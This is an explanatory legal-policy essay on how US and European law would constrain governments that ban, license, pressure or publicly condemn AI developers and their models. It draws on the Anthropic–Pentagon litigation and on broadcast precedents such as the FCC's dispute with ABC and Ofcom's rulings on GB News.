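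| Refusal to buy | Retaliation for speech | The government's freedom to choose suppliers |
| Published finding alone | Unfair damage to reputation | No "final action" to review |

### Are a model's answers speech?

The First Amendment stops the government from abridging freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. The closest case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social-media companies remove and rank posts. The majority wrote that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state can't interfere just to get a better balance of views. That reasoning would be a serious problem for any law requiring chatbots to be politically balanced. But the Court sent both cases back without finally ruling on either law.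 Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves decisions about posts to an AI tool.

Developers can argue that they resemble editors, since they choose the training data and write guidelines for how a model should answer. But nobody at the company chose or read any particular answer before the user did. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

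Users' rights may matter most for foreign models. A Chinese company operating abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read what it produces. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. American users of DeepSeek could cite that case against a ban based on Chinese Communist Party talking points in its answers.

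Judges will probably give a model's political answers at least some protection, if only for the sake of the people who read them. The argument for protection is much weaker when a model breaks into computer networks, because that is an action, even if the model does it by writing text.

### Bans and licences

If a model's answers are speech, a ban based on the opinions in them would almost certainly fail in court. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows what kind of reason might work instead. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The government had argued that China could collect Americans' data and manipulate what they saw. The justices relied on the data collection argument and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. A ban on a Chinese model because attackers can easily hijack its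 agents would therefore be easier to defend in court than one based on its views about Taiwan. It would also help the government if its testers had kept their findings on security separate from those on political views, which CAISI did not do in its 2025 announcement about DeepSeek.

A requirement to get approval before releasing a model would raise a different problem. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on public property, on any terms the mayor thought "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a newspaper could challenge this system without applying for a permit or showing that the mayor had abused it. The majority reasoned that publishers who depend on an official's goodwill will censor themselves, and that without standards a court can't tell a legitimate refusal from a political one.

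Both reasons apply to a law that lets an official block any model found "unsafe" without defining the word. But the rule covers only licences closely connected with expression. The majority said that building permits, for example, usually fall outside it, and the government would argue that a licence based purely on hacking scores is more like a building permit.

Even a licensing system with clear standards needs fair procedures if it judges content. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema operator, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. He was convicted even though the state conceded that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set three conditions for film censorship. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court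 must decide promptly.

If a government blocked a model over its answers, these procedures would put the burden on the government, and officials could not delay the launch indefinitely by asking for more tests. The Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that content-neutral permit systems don't need these procedures, though they do need adequate standards. Developers would therefore have much stronger procedural rights under a content test than under a capability test, even though a wrong result on either could harm them just as much.

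A developer can also challenge the government's reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", such as those that ignore an important part of the problem or contradict the evidence. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a false explanation. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the census to ask about citizenship and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court agreed that he had the power to add the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason was contrived.

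The same reasoning would apply if a minister decided to punish a developer and then commissioned a test to justify it. But judges normally look only at the documents the agency relied on, and they want strong evidence of bad faith before investigating motives. A developer would therefore need dated documents or messages.

### Could export-control law support withdrawing a model?

In June 2026, the government used export controls instead of a licensing law to get Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology for national security or foreign policy reasons. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce probably used its power to impose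 a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a general rule.

A government's legal case is strongest for restricting exports of a model's weights, because sending them abroad transfers the model itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, just before companies had to comply.

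The case is weaker when foreigners only send questions to a model on an American server, because they receive answers, not the weights. Since 2009, Commerce has advised cloud companies that letting foreign customers use computing power on their servers isn't normally an export. Commerce could reply that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That would justify restricting those answers, or perhaps foreigners' access to a model that readily gives them. It would not easily justify withdrawing a model from Americans, which the June directive did not formally require.

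A developer would still find an export control harder to challenge in court than an ordinary ban, because the 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. The developer couldn't rely on the census ruling, even if the government's reason was contrived. But the developer could argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act or violated the Constitution.

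Lawsuits over encryption offer some guidance on the constitutional argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A year earlier, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, another appeals court had ruled that the export-licensing system for encryption lacked the safeguards required by *Freedman*. That court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* isn't binding.

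Export law could probably justify a short restriction on foreign access to a model with a proven, dangerous hacking ability. It is a doubtful basis for shutting down a hosted model and a very weak one for acting against a model's opinions. But the June controls lasted 18 days, and few lawsuits reach a judgment that quickly.

### Threats

Officials can break the law without issuing an order. In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. It could not ban books, so it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court called this a system of censorship, although no distributor was legally obliged to obey. An evaluation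 body that circulated a list of unsafe models while officials hinted at consequences would be acting much like the commission.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) gives the current test for when official pressure on speech is unlawful. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the case proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress its speech. Courts consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient took the message as a threat. A plaintiff who proves such a threat may still not receive compensation. In 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune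 from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

*Vullo* would forbid an official from telling a cloud company that its contracts depended on dropping a model whose answers about immigration the official disliked. It offers less protection when officials press a company to hold back a model because of its capabilities. Even if the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 carried an implied threat, OpenAI would have to show that officials wanted to suppress speech and not just to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

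Users have a harder time than developers challenging government pressure in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no right to sue, because they couldn't show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. A user who notices that a chatbot has stopped discussing a subject would face the same objection. The developer would know whether officials had threatened it, but might not sue because it wants to stay on good terms with them.

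### Refusing to buy

Courts give a government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because it has to choose its suppliers. An immigration agency, for example, can reject a chatbot that gives poor answers about immigration law. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government generally can't end a contract because the contractor criticised it. The contractor in that case was a Kansas rubbish haulier who had publicly criticised the county commissioners. Courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in getting its work done. This is called the *Pickering* test, after an earlier case about a teacher.

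The Court added another limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), ruling that the government can't use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for. By analogy, officials could insist on neutral answers in a model built for them, as President Trump's order on "woke AI" does. They would find it harder to defend cancelling a contract for coding software because the developer's public chatbot had offended them.

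### Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began as a disagreement over contract terms. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

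On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

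Hegseth then made two formal designations under different laws. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) why this led to two cases. Anthropic could challenge one designation in an ordinary federal court in California, but challenges under the other law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict.

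In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government had argued that the dispute was about a contract and involved no protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin pointed to the Pentagon's four-page risk memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. She also noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She found that the *Pickering* test didn't apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors went far beyond choosing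 a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

The government also lost on procedure. The law in Lin's case, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin found that the law covers secret attacks, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, which the law requires him to do. He had also relied on a risk assessment by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic received no warning, so it couldn't correct Michael's claim that the company might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic has no access to models once they are running on military systems, and the government stopped relying on Michael's claim.

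Lin cited the census case when she found signs of pretext. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result it was supposed to support. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract talks to say, "I think we are very close here." Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. She didn't decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, the question that would matter most to a developer penalised for its model's answers.

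In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. He also found the procedure fair because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its decision and reasons and then let it respond. The law normally requires notice beforehand but allows a delay for urgent national security reasons.

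Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the designation harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

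The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She didn't decide the free-speech question. All three judges were appointed by Republican presidents, so the panel didn't split along party lines.

The two rulings are partly compatible. They concern different laws, and Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the boycott, which a contract dispute can't explain. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott. But the judges drew opposite conclusions about the motive for the designations from much the same events. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute. It doesn't explain why the Pentagon treated press coverage as a security risk in its memo, and Lin's account is more convincing on that point.

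Neither designation was based on a failed test. The Pentagon and its cloud providers had tested each version of Claude before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's file explaining why those tests would miss sabotage. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If opacity and a lack of trust are enough to justify exclusion, a developer can't avoid it by passing tests, because every large model is opaque. In the California case, the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect.

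Thayer (2026), defending the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of essential technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't show that the supplier is a saboteur.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive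 in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

### When the government only publishes a finding

A developer is in the weakest legal position when a government report labels it unsafe but it faces no ban or threat and loses no contract. Courts can usually review only "final" agency action, meaning that the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. A damaging report may meet the first condition but not the second.

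The tobacco industry lost a lawsuit over a government report because the report imposed no duties on anyone. In January 1993, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report classifying second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen, and tobacco companies and growers sued. In 1998, a federal judge in North Carolina threw out the report's main chapters, finding that the EPA had committed itself to a conclusion before doing the research and had loosened its statistical standard from 95% to 90% confidence. An appeals court reversed that ruling in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002) without deciding whether the criticisms were right. The law behind the report authorised only research and the publication of information, and the employers and local governments that banned smoking after reading it had chosen to do so.

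The appeals judges worried that otherwise almost any government publication could end up in court. Later science supports some of that caution. In 2006, the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke does cause lung cancer, so the 1998 ruling had struck down a correct warning. But a false report would have had the same legal protection.

No statute gives CAISI's reports legal force, and companies that avoid a model after reading one do so by choice. A First Amendment claim would be difficult. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let the government classify three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain as "political propaganda" because the label didn't stop anyone from showing them. If CAISI called a model's answers propaganda, the government would cite that case.

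A company isn't entitled to a fair hearing when a government label only harms its reputation, but it is when the label also automatically takes away a legal right. Lawyers call this rule "stigma-plus". In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied it to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", making it ineligible for certain contracts. Before listing Hesai, the government should have given it notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to reply. If a procurement rule barred agencies from buying any model that CAISI called unsafe, the model's developer could make the same argument.

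Whether a court can review an announcement depends more on its effect than its form. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Hegseth's boycott order as final action, even though he only posted it on social media, because it directed contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately. But the court dismissed part of the claim against five departments and agencies, including Commerce and NASA, because Anthropic hadn't shown that their steps to stop using Claude were final decisions. An agency that keeps calling its finding "preliminary" could therefore damage a developer for months and avoid this kind of review.

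### How European law differs

European courts allow governments to restrict more speech than American courts do, but they ask whether each restriction is proportionate. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits limits that are set out in law, serve a listed aim such as national security, and are "necessary in a democratic society". In *RT France v. Council* (2022), an EU court upheld a temporary ban on a Russian state broadcaster, partly because of its propaganda for the invasion of Ukraine. A European court might therefore uphold a ban on a model that spread similar propaganda, where an American court would strike it down. But in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking the whole of Google Sites to suppress one page. A government that blocked an entire model over a few offensive answers would have to explain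 why a narrower measure would not work.

If the European Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU law has the same gap for bare findings, because the EU's courts can annul only acts with legal effects. A company can still claim damages, but in *Malagutti-Vezinhet v. Commission* (2004), a French apple exporter lost its claim over a food-safety alert that named it, partly because authorities may issue warnings before a risk is certain.

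British judges are more willing to review a report that isn't legally binding. They have more than once quashed findings by the parliamentary ombudsman, who can only make recommendations. A developer could probably ask them to review a finding by UK AISI, but it would have to show that the testers acted unlawfully, unfairly or irrationally. Judges rarely second-guess a technical assessment.

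## What do broadcast regulators show about policing content?

American television and radio stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which may renew it only if the station has served the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Congress has never defined that phrase precisely. Broadcasting is the closest precedent for official judgments about what AI models say, because a public body applies a vague standard to speakers and can put them out of business. The FCC has had this power since 1934, under presidents of both parties who disliked some of what stations broadcast.

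The traditional justification for policing broadcast content is that frequencies are scarce. Two stations can't use the same channel in the same area, so the government has to choose between them. The FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) also argues that stations get valuable airwaves for free and owe the public something in return. The Supreme Court relied on scarcity in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), when it let the FCC make a Pennsylvania radio station give reply time to an author whom a preacher had attacked on air. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, it refused to let Florida impose a similar duty on newspapers.

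### The FCC's safeguards on paper

The Communications Act of 1934 denies the FCC "the power of censorship". The FCC has five seats, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. Broadcast licences normally last eight years. If the FCC can't conclude that a renewal would serve the public, it must hold a hearing, and the station can keep broadcasting until the courts have finished with the case.

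The FCC nevertheless introduced two policies on content in 1949. One was the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. According to *Petition for Special Relief* (Barrett, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a filing by former FCC commissioners and senior officials, the FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987 because it had concluded that the doctrine made stations avoid controversy, even though the agency rarely enforced it and usually deferred to editors. Congress tried to write the doctrine into law that year, but President Reagan vetoed the bill.

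Supporters of the doctrine could point to real abuses, and regulators can fail by tolerating such abuses as well as by harassing good stations. In the 1960s, WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, kept supporters of civil rights off the air. The FCC twice renewed its licence despite complaints, and a federal appeals court overruled the agency in 1969.

The news distortion policy, also from 1949, still exists, but the FCC later made it very hard to apply. The FCC needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an internal memo or an insider's testimony, that a station deliberately distorted the news. The distortion must concern a significant event and involve the station's owners, top management or news managers. In 1969, the FCC considered a CBS documentary that showed a baby supposedly dying of hunger. The baby had in fact been born prematurely, but the FCC took no action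 because it had no outside evidence that CBS had lied.

Between 1969 and 2019, the FCC found stations liable for distortion only eight times, and only once after 1985. Most of these cases involved staged or invented events. Since 1992, a narrower rule has covered hoaxes. It applies only if a station knowingly broadcasts false information about a crime or catastrophe, could foresee substantial public harm, and directly causes such harm.

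### Pressure from earlier presidents

Democrats used the fairness doctrine against conservative radio in the 1960s. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described the campaign in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). Party workers monitored right-wing programmes and helped people demand free time to reply. Friendly quoted Bill Ruder, an official in President Kennedy's Commerce Department, as saying that the strategy was to harass these broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue. Friendly also linked the writer who demanded reply time in the *Red Lion* case to the campaign.

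Richard Nixon preferred to threaten licences. On a White House tape from September 1972, he predicted that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both licences, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in her memoir that defending them cost more than $1 million. In both campaigns, broadcasters could suffer for what they had aired without losing a case at the FCC.

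### Jimmy Kimmel and the early review of ABC's licences

In September 2025, ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel commented on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. FCC chairman Brendan Carr accused Kimmel of trying to mislead the public. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said on a podcast on 17 September, and warned of "additional work for the FCC ahead" if companies didn't act on Kimmel. Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival, announced it would stop showing the programme. It said it had not spoken to the FCC beforehand. ABC suspended Kimmel within hours, and the suspension lasted six days, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026).

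A formal news distortion case against Jimmy Kimmel would almost certainly have failed. He was a comedian delivering a monologue, and FCC Chair Brendan Carr produced no outside evidence of deliberate falsification. But the safeguards against weak distortion claims only apply when the FCC has to justify a finding, and ABC gave in and suspended Kimmel's show long before that.

CBS had already shown how a pending merger can have the same effect. In July 2025, its parent company, Paramount, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. About three weeks later, the FCC approved Paramount's sale to Skydance, which had promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. Paramount said the settlement had nothing to do with the sale. Skydance's promise was formally voluntary, so CBS had no order to appeal.

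The pressure on ABC became formal in 2026. On 27 April, Trump called on the network to fire Kimmel over a joke about the first lady. The next day, the FCC's Media Bureau ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days. Their licences were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031, according to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Former FCC officials, in a comment published by Protect Democracy (2026), said the agency had not used early renewal for more than 50 years, although it had ordered one from a smaller company, Bridge News, the day before the ABC order. WABC-TV's *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* quotes a press report suggesting that the earlier order gave the FCC "plausible deniability".

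### Carr's defence

In letters to members of Congress, Carr (2026) says that the FCC ordered the early review because of its investigation, begun in March 2025, into whether ABC's owner, Disney, discriminated by race or sex in its diversity programmes. He says that Disney's answers were deficient. An FCC rule allows early renewal when an application is "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". Carr also cites the Bridge News order as evidence that he hasn't singled out Disney, and argues that a regulator can't ignore a duty that Congress gave it.

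The discrimination inquiry began a year before the joke, so Carr didn't invent it in response. But FCC staff didn't send Disney their eleven-page explanation of what was wrong with its answers until 15 May, more than two weeks after the renewal order. By August, ABC had responded to more than 600 requests and handed over 13,000 pages. Carr also weakened his explanation on 22 July, when he said the review would consider ABC's decision not to show a speech by Trump live, which had no bearing on whether Disney discriminated against its employees.

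Carr also argues that Democrats used the same powers. In 2021, two Democratic members of Congress wrote to AT&T about its carriage of right-wing channels, and Carr says a wider campaign led several cable companies to drop one or more of them. He accuses President Biden's FCC of failing for years to process hundreds of licence renewals for Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster. He also accuses it of granting a "Soros shortcut" by letting investors linked to the Democratic donor George Soros skip the usual procedure when they took over a radio company with more than 200 stations. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC at the time, replied that it had handled earlier bankruptcies the same way.

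Some of these complaints deserve to be taken seriously. If Democrats held up Sinclair's renewals for political reasons, they were using delay against an opponent, just as ABC's supporters accuse Carr of doing. The letter to AT&T came from legislators, not the FCC, but the company could reasonably have worried about annoying members of the party in power. But Carr's letters include no example of a Democratic chair publicly threatening a station over a particular programme. If both parties have abused the power, that is a better argument for limiting it than for letting the current chairman use it.

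The handling of old complaints is harder to judge. In January 2025, just before Trump took office, FCC staff dismissed three complaints about election coverage on ABC, CBS and NBC, and a petition against the licence of a Fox station in Philadelphia. Carr reopened the three complaints within days but let the Fox dismissal stand. He says that the Biden FCC had taken public comments on the Fox petition for more than a year but had dismissed the CBS complaint without any, so he was giving CBS's critics the same process. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but an agency can apparently also keep one broadcaster under threat and shield another by not acting. The complaint against ABC was still open 19 months later, while the group challenging Fox's licence can't get a final ruling that it could take to court. Law360's *FCC Evading Courts With 'Gamesmanship,' DC Circ. Told* reports the group's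 accusation that the agency is avoiding judicial review. In November, the FCC denied that it was stalling.

### Pressure without a decision to appeal

ABC and Disney sued the FCC on 18 August 2026, claiming unlawful retaliation for speech. The FCC answered that it had issued no order a court could review. It argued that only a federal appeals court can hear challenges to its final orders, and that ABC's stations could operate as usual in the meantime. If the FCC took too long, ABC could ask the appeals court to make the agency decide.

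This argument has some force, since courts would struggle if every company under investigation could sue before the investigation ended. But it would have left ABC with no remedy for the threat itself. ABC argued that the law doesn't let the FCC grant a renewal so far ahead, so the review could only go against the network or drag on. Its lawyers said it was already changing its programmes. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that ABC streamed Trump's July speech online when it otherwise wouldn't have, put Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and stopped inviting candidates onto its talk show *The View* before the November elections. ABC's account of its motives is a plaintiff's claim, but the changes themselves are easy to verify.

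On 25 November, Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden appointee, blocked the early review. "This is not a close case," she wrote. She found that Trump had called eleven times in two years for ABC to lose its licences, and concluded that Carr had treated the president's words as "marching orders". She also found that Disney had responded to the FCC's questions about its diversity policies. She rejected the argument that ABC had to wait for a decision, reasoning that a retaliatory review does harm even if the stations keep their licences.

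AliKhan's ruling is a preliminary injunction, so she has found only that ABC will probably win. *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that the FCC will appeal. AliKhan also refused to ban informal threats, as ABC had requested, because the network hadn't specified what future threats it feared (Associated Press, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, 2026). Courts can forbid coercive threats in principle, but this order does nothing about the kind of remark that preceded Kimmel's suspension. It also came three weeks after the elections, too late to help any candidate whom *The View* had not invited.

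The limit on seats per party did little to restrain Carr. The FCC has three sitting members, two Republicans and one Democrat, Anna Gomez, and the Media Bureau issued the renewal order without a commission vote. But the limit does give the minority party a platform inside the agency. Gomez used hers to attack the review, and Commander (2026) points out in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* that Carr had a similar platform under Biden, who renominated him in 2023.

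Opposition to Carr's use of these powers crosses party lines. Five of the seven former commissioners behind the November 2025 petition to repeal the news distortion policy are Republicans. The petitioners argue that the hoax rule already covers the few cases worth punishing. Carr replied "How about no" on social media, and in April 2026 the petitioners asked the D.C. Circuit to make the FCC answer formally, according to Protect Democracy's *Former FCC officials & broadcast journalists ask court to compel FCC response* (2026). Republican senator Ted Cruz called the threats over Kimmel "dangerous as hell". Justice Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, cited the threats in a June 2026 opinion on the president's power to dismiss commissioners.

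Conservative groups disagree about the ABC review. The Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, notes that some asked the FCC to refuse the renewals on the grounds that the network is biased. Others urged the FCC to stop the review. In a statement published by the FCC (2026), Gomez cites their warning that a later administration could use the same process against conservative and religious stations.

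### Ofcom and GB News

Britain regulates the content of broadcasts more strictly than the United States does. The Communications Act 2003 requires television and radio stations to present news with "due impartiality", and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces this through a published code. Ofcom defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and type of programme, so a station needn't give every view equal time. Outside the news, a station can often balance one programme on a political controversy with another in the same series. These rules don't apply to newspapers or websites.

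Ofcom acts only after a broadcast. If it thinks a programme may have broken the code, it sends the station a provisional view and considers the reply. It then publishes a decision that names the rule and gives reasons. A station can ask the High Court to review the decision, even if Ofcom has imposed no penalty.

GB News, a right-leaning channel, successfully challenged Ofcom in court in 2025. The channel employed several Conservative politicians as presenters, including the former minister Jacob Rees-Mogg. Ofcom's code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in "news programmes", except in unusual circumstances. In March 2024, Ofcom decided that GB News had broken the rules in two episodes of Rees-Mogg's show. In one, he covered the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump as it came in. Ofcom reasoned that he was presenting news at that point, even though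 most of the programme was discussion.

In February 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice overturned both of Ofcom's decisions against GB News. She held that the code separates news programmes from current-affairs programmes, and that Ofcom couldn't treat one show as both. She didn't have to decide whether Rees-Mogg had been fair, because GB News won on the wording of the rule. Ofcom withdrew its findings against three other GB News programmes, then publicly proposed a new rule to stop politicians presenting news in any type of programme.

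A published rule and written reasons didn't stop Ofcom from misreading its own code, but they let GB News show a court exactly where the mistake was. The case took less than a year from decision to judgment, and the channel stayed on the air throughout. ABC, by contrast, had to persuade a judge that the FCC's motives were bad, which is much harder to prove than a misreading and requires a court to decide whether officials are telling the truth.

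Ofcom has also ruled against a programme that helped the government of the day. In May 2024, it found that GB News had given the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a mostly uncontested platform in a live question-and-answer session, and it later fined the channel £100,000. GB News called the fine an attack on free speech, while critics on the left think Ofcom has been too lenient with the channel. Ofcom's published decisions let each side check its reasoning, though complaints from both sides don't prove that it is neutral.

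British ministers can still put pressure on Ofcom. They choose its chair, and in 2021 they restarted the competition for the job after an interview panel rejected Paul Dacre, a former *Daily Mail* editor whom the prime minister reportedly favoured. Dacre eventually withdrew. Britain's better record on reasoned decisions therefore depends on ministers' restraint as well as Ofcom's procedures.

### Which safeguards would work for AI?

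The scarcity argument for regulating broadcasters doesn't apply to AI. A developer needs chips and electricity but no exclusive frequency, and one company's chatbot doesn't prevent another from operating. American courts would therefore have little reason to give the government more control over opinions in a model's output than over opinions in a newspaper.

Ofcom's way of judging individual programmes would also work badly for chatbots. Everyone who watched Rees-Mogg saw the same broadcast, and the judge could consult a record of it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently for two users, or for one user on two days. Suppose a model answers ten million political questions a day and slants one answer in 10,000. It would give 1,000 slanted answers a day, and an official who wanted to embarrass the developer could easily find one. Testers would therefore have to measure how often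 slant occurs across many prompts. Judging balance across a series doesn't suit chatbots either, because a user who gets a left-leaning answer gains nothing from someone else's right-leaning one.

The FCC's demand for outside evidence would transfer much better to AI evaluation. Trump's order on "woke AI" forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model, and slanted answers alone can't prove intent, because the slant may come from the training data. Before accusing a developer of deliberate bias, an evaluation body could require evidence such as a training instruction, a hidden prompt or testimony from an employee. Without that evidence, it could still publish the slant it measured. The same requirement would be dangerous in a capability test, because a model that can help build a weapon is a threat whatever its developer intended.

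The hoax rule is a useful model for keeping content tests narrow, because it covers false statements that cause serious harm, not opinions. A comparable AI test might check whether a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date. But the requirement that a station *knows* the information is false would need adapting, since a developer rarely sees an answer before the user does. A rule could instead apply once someone has reported the error to the developer and the developer has had time to fix it.

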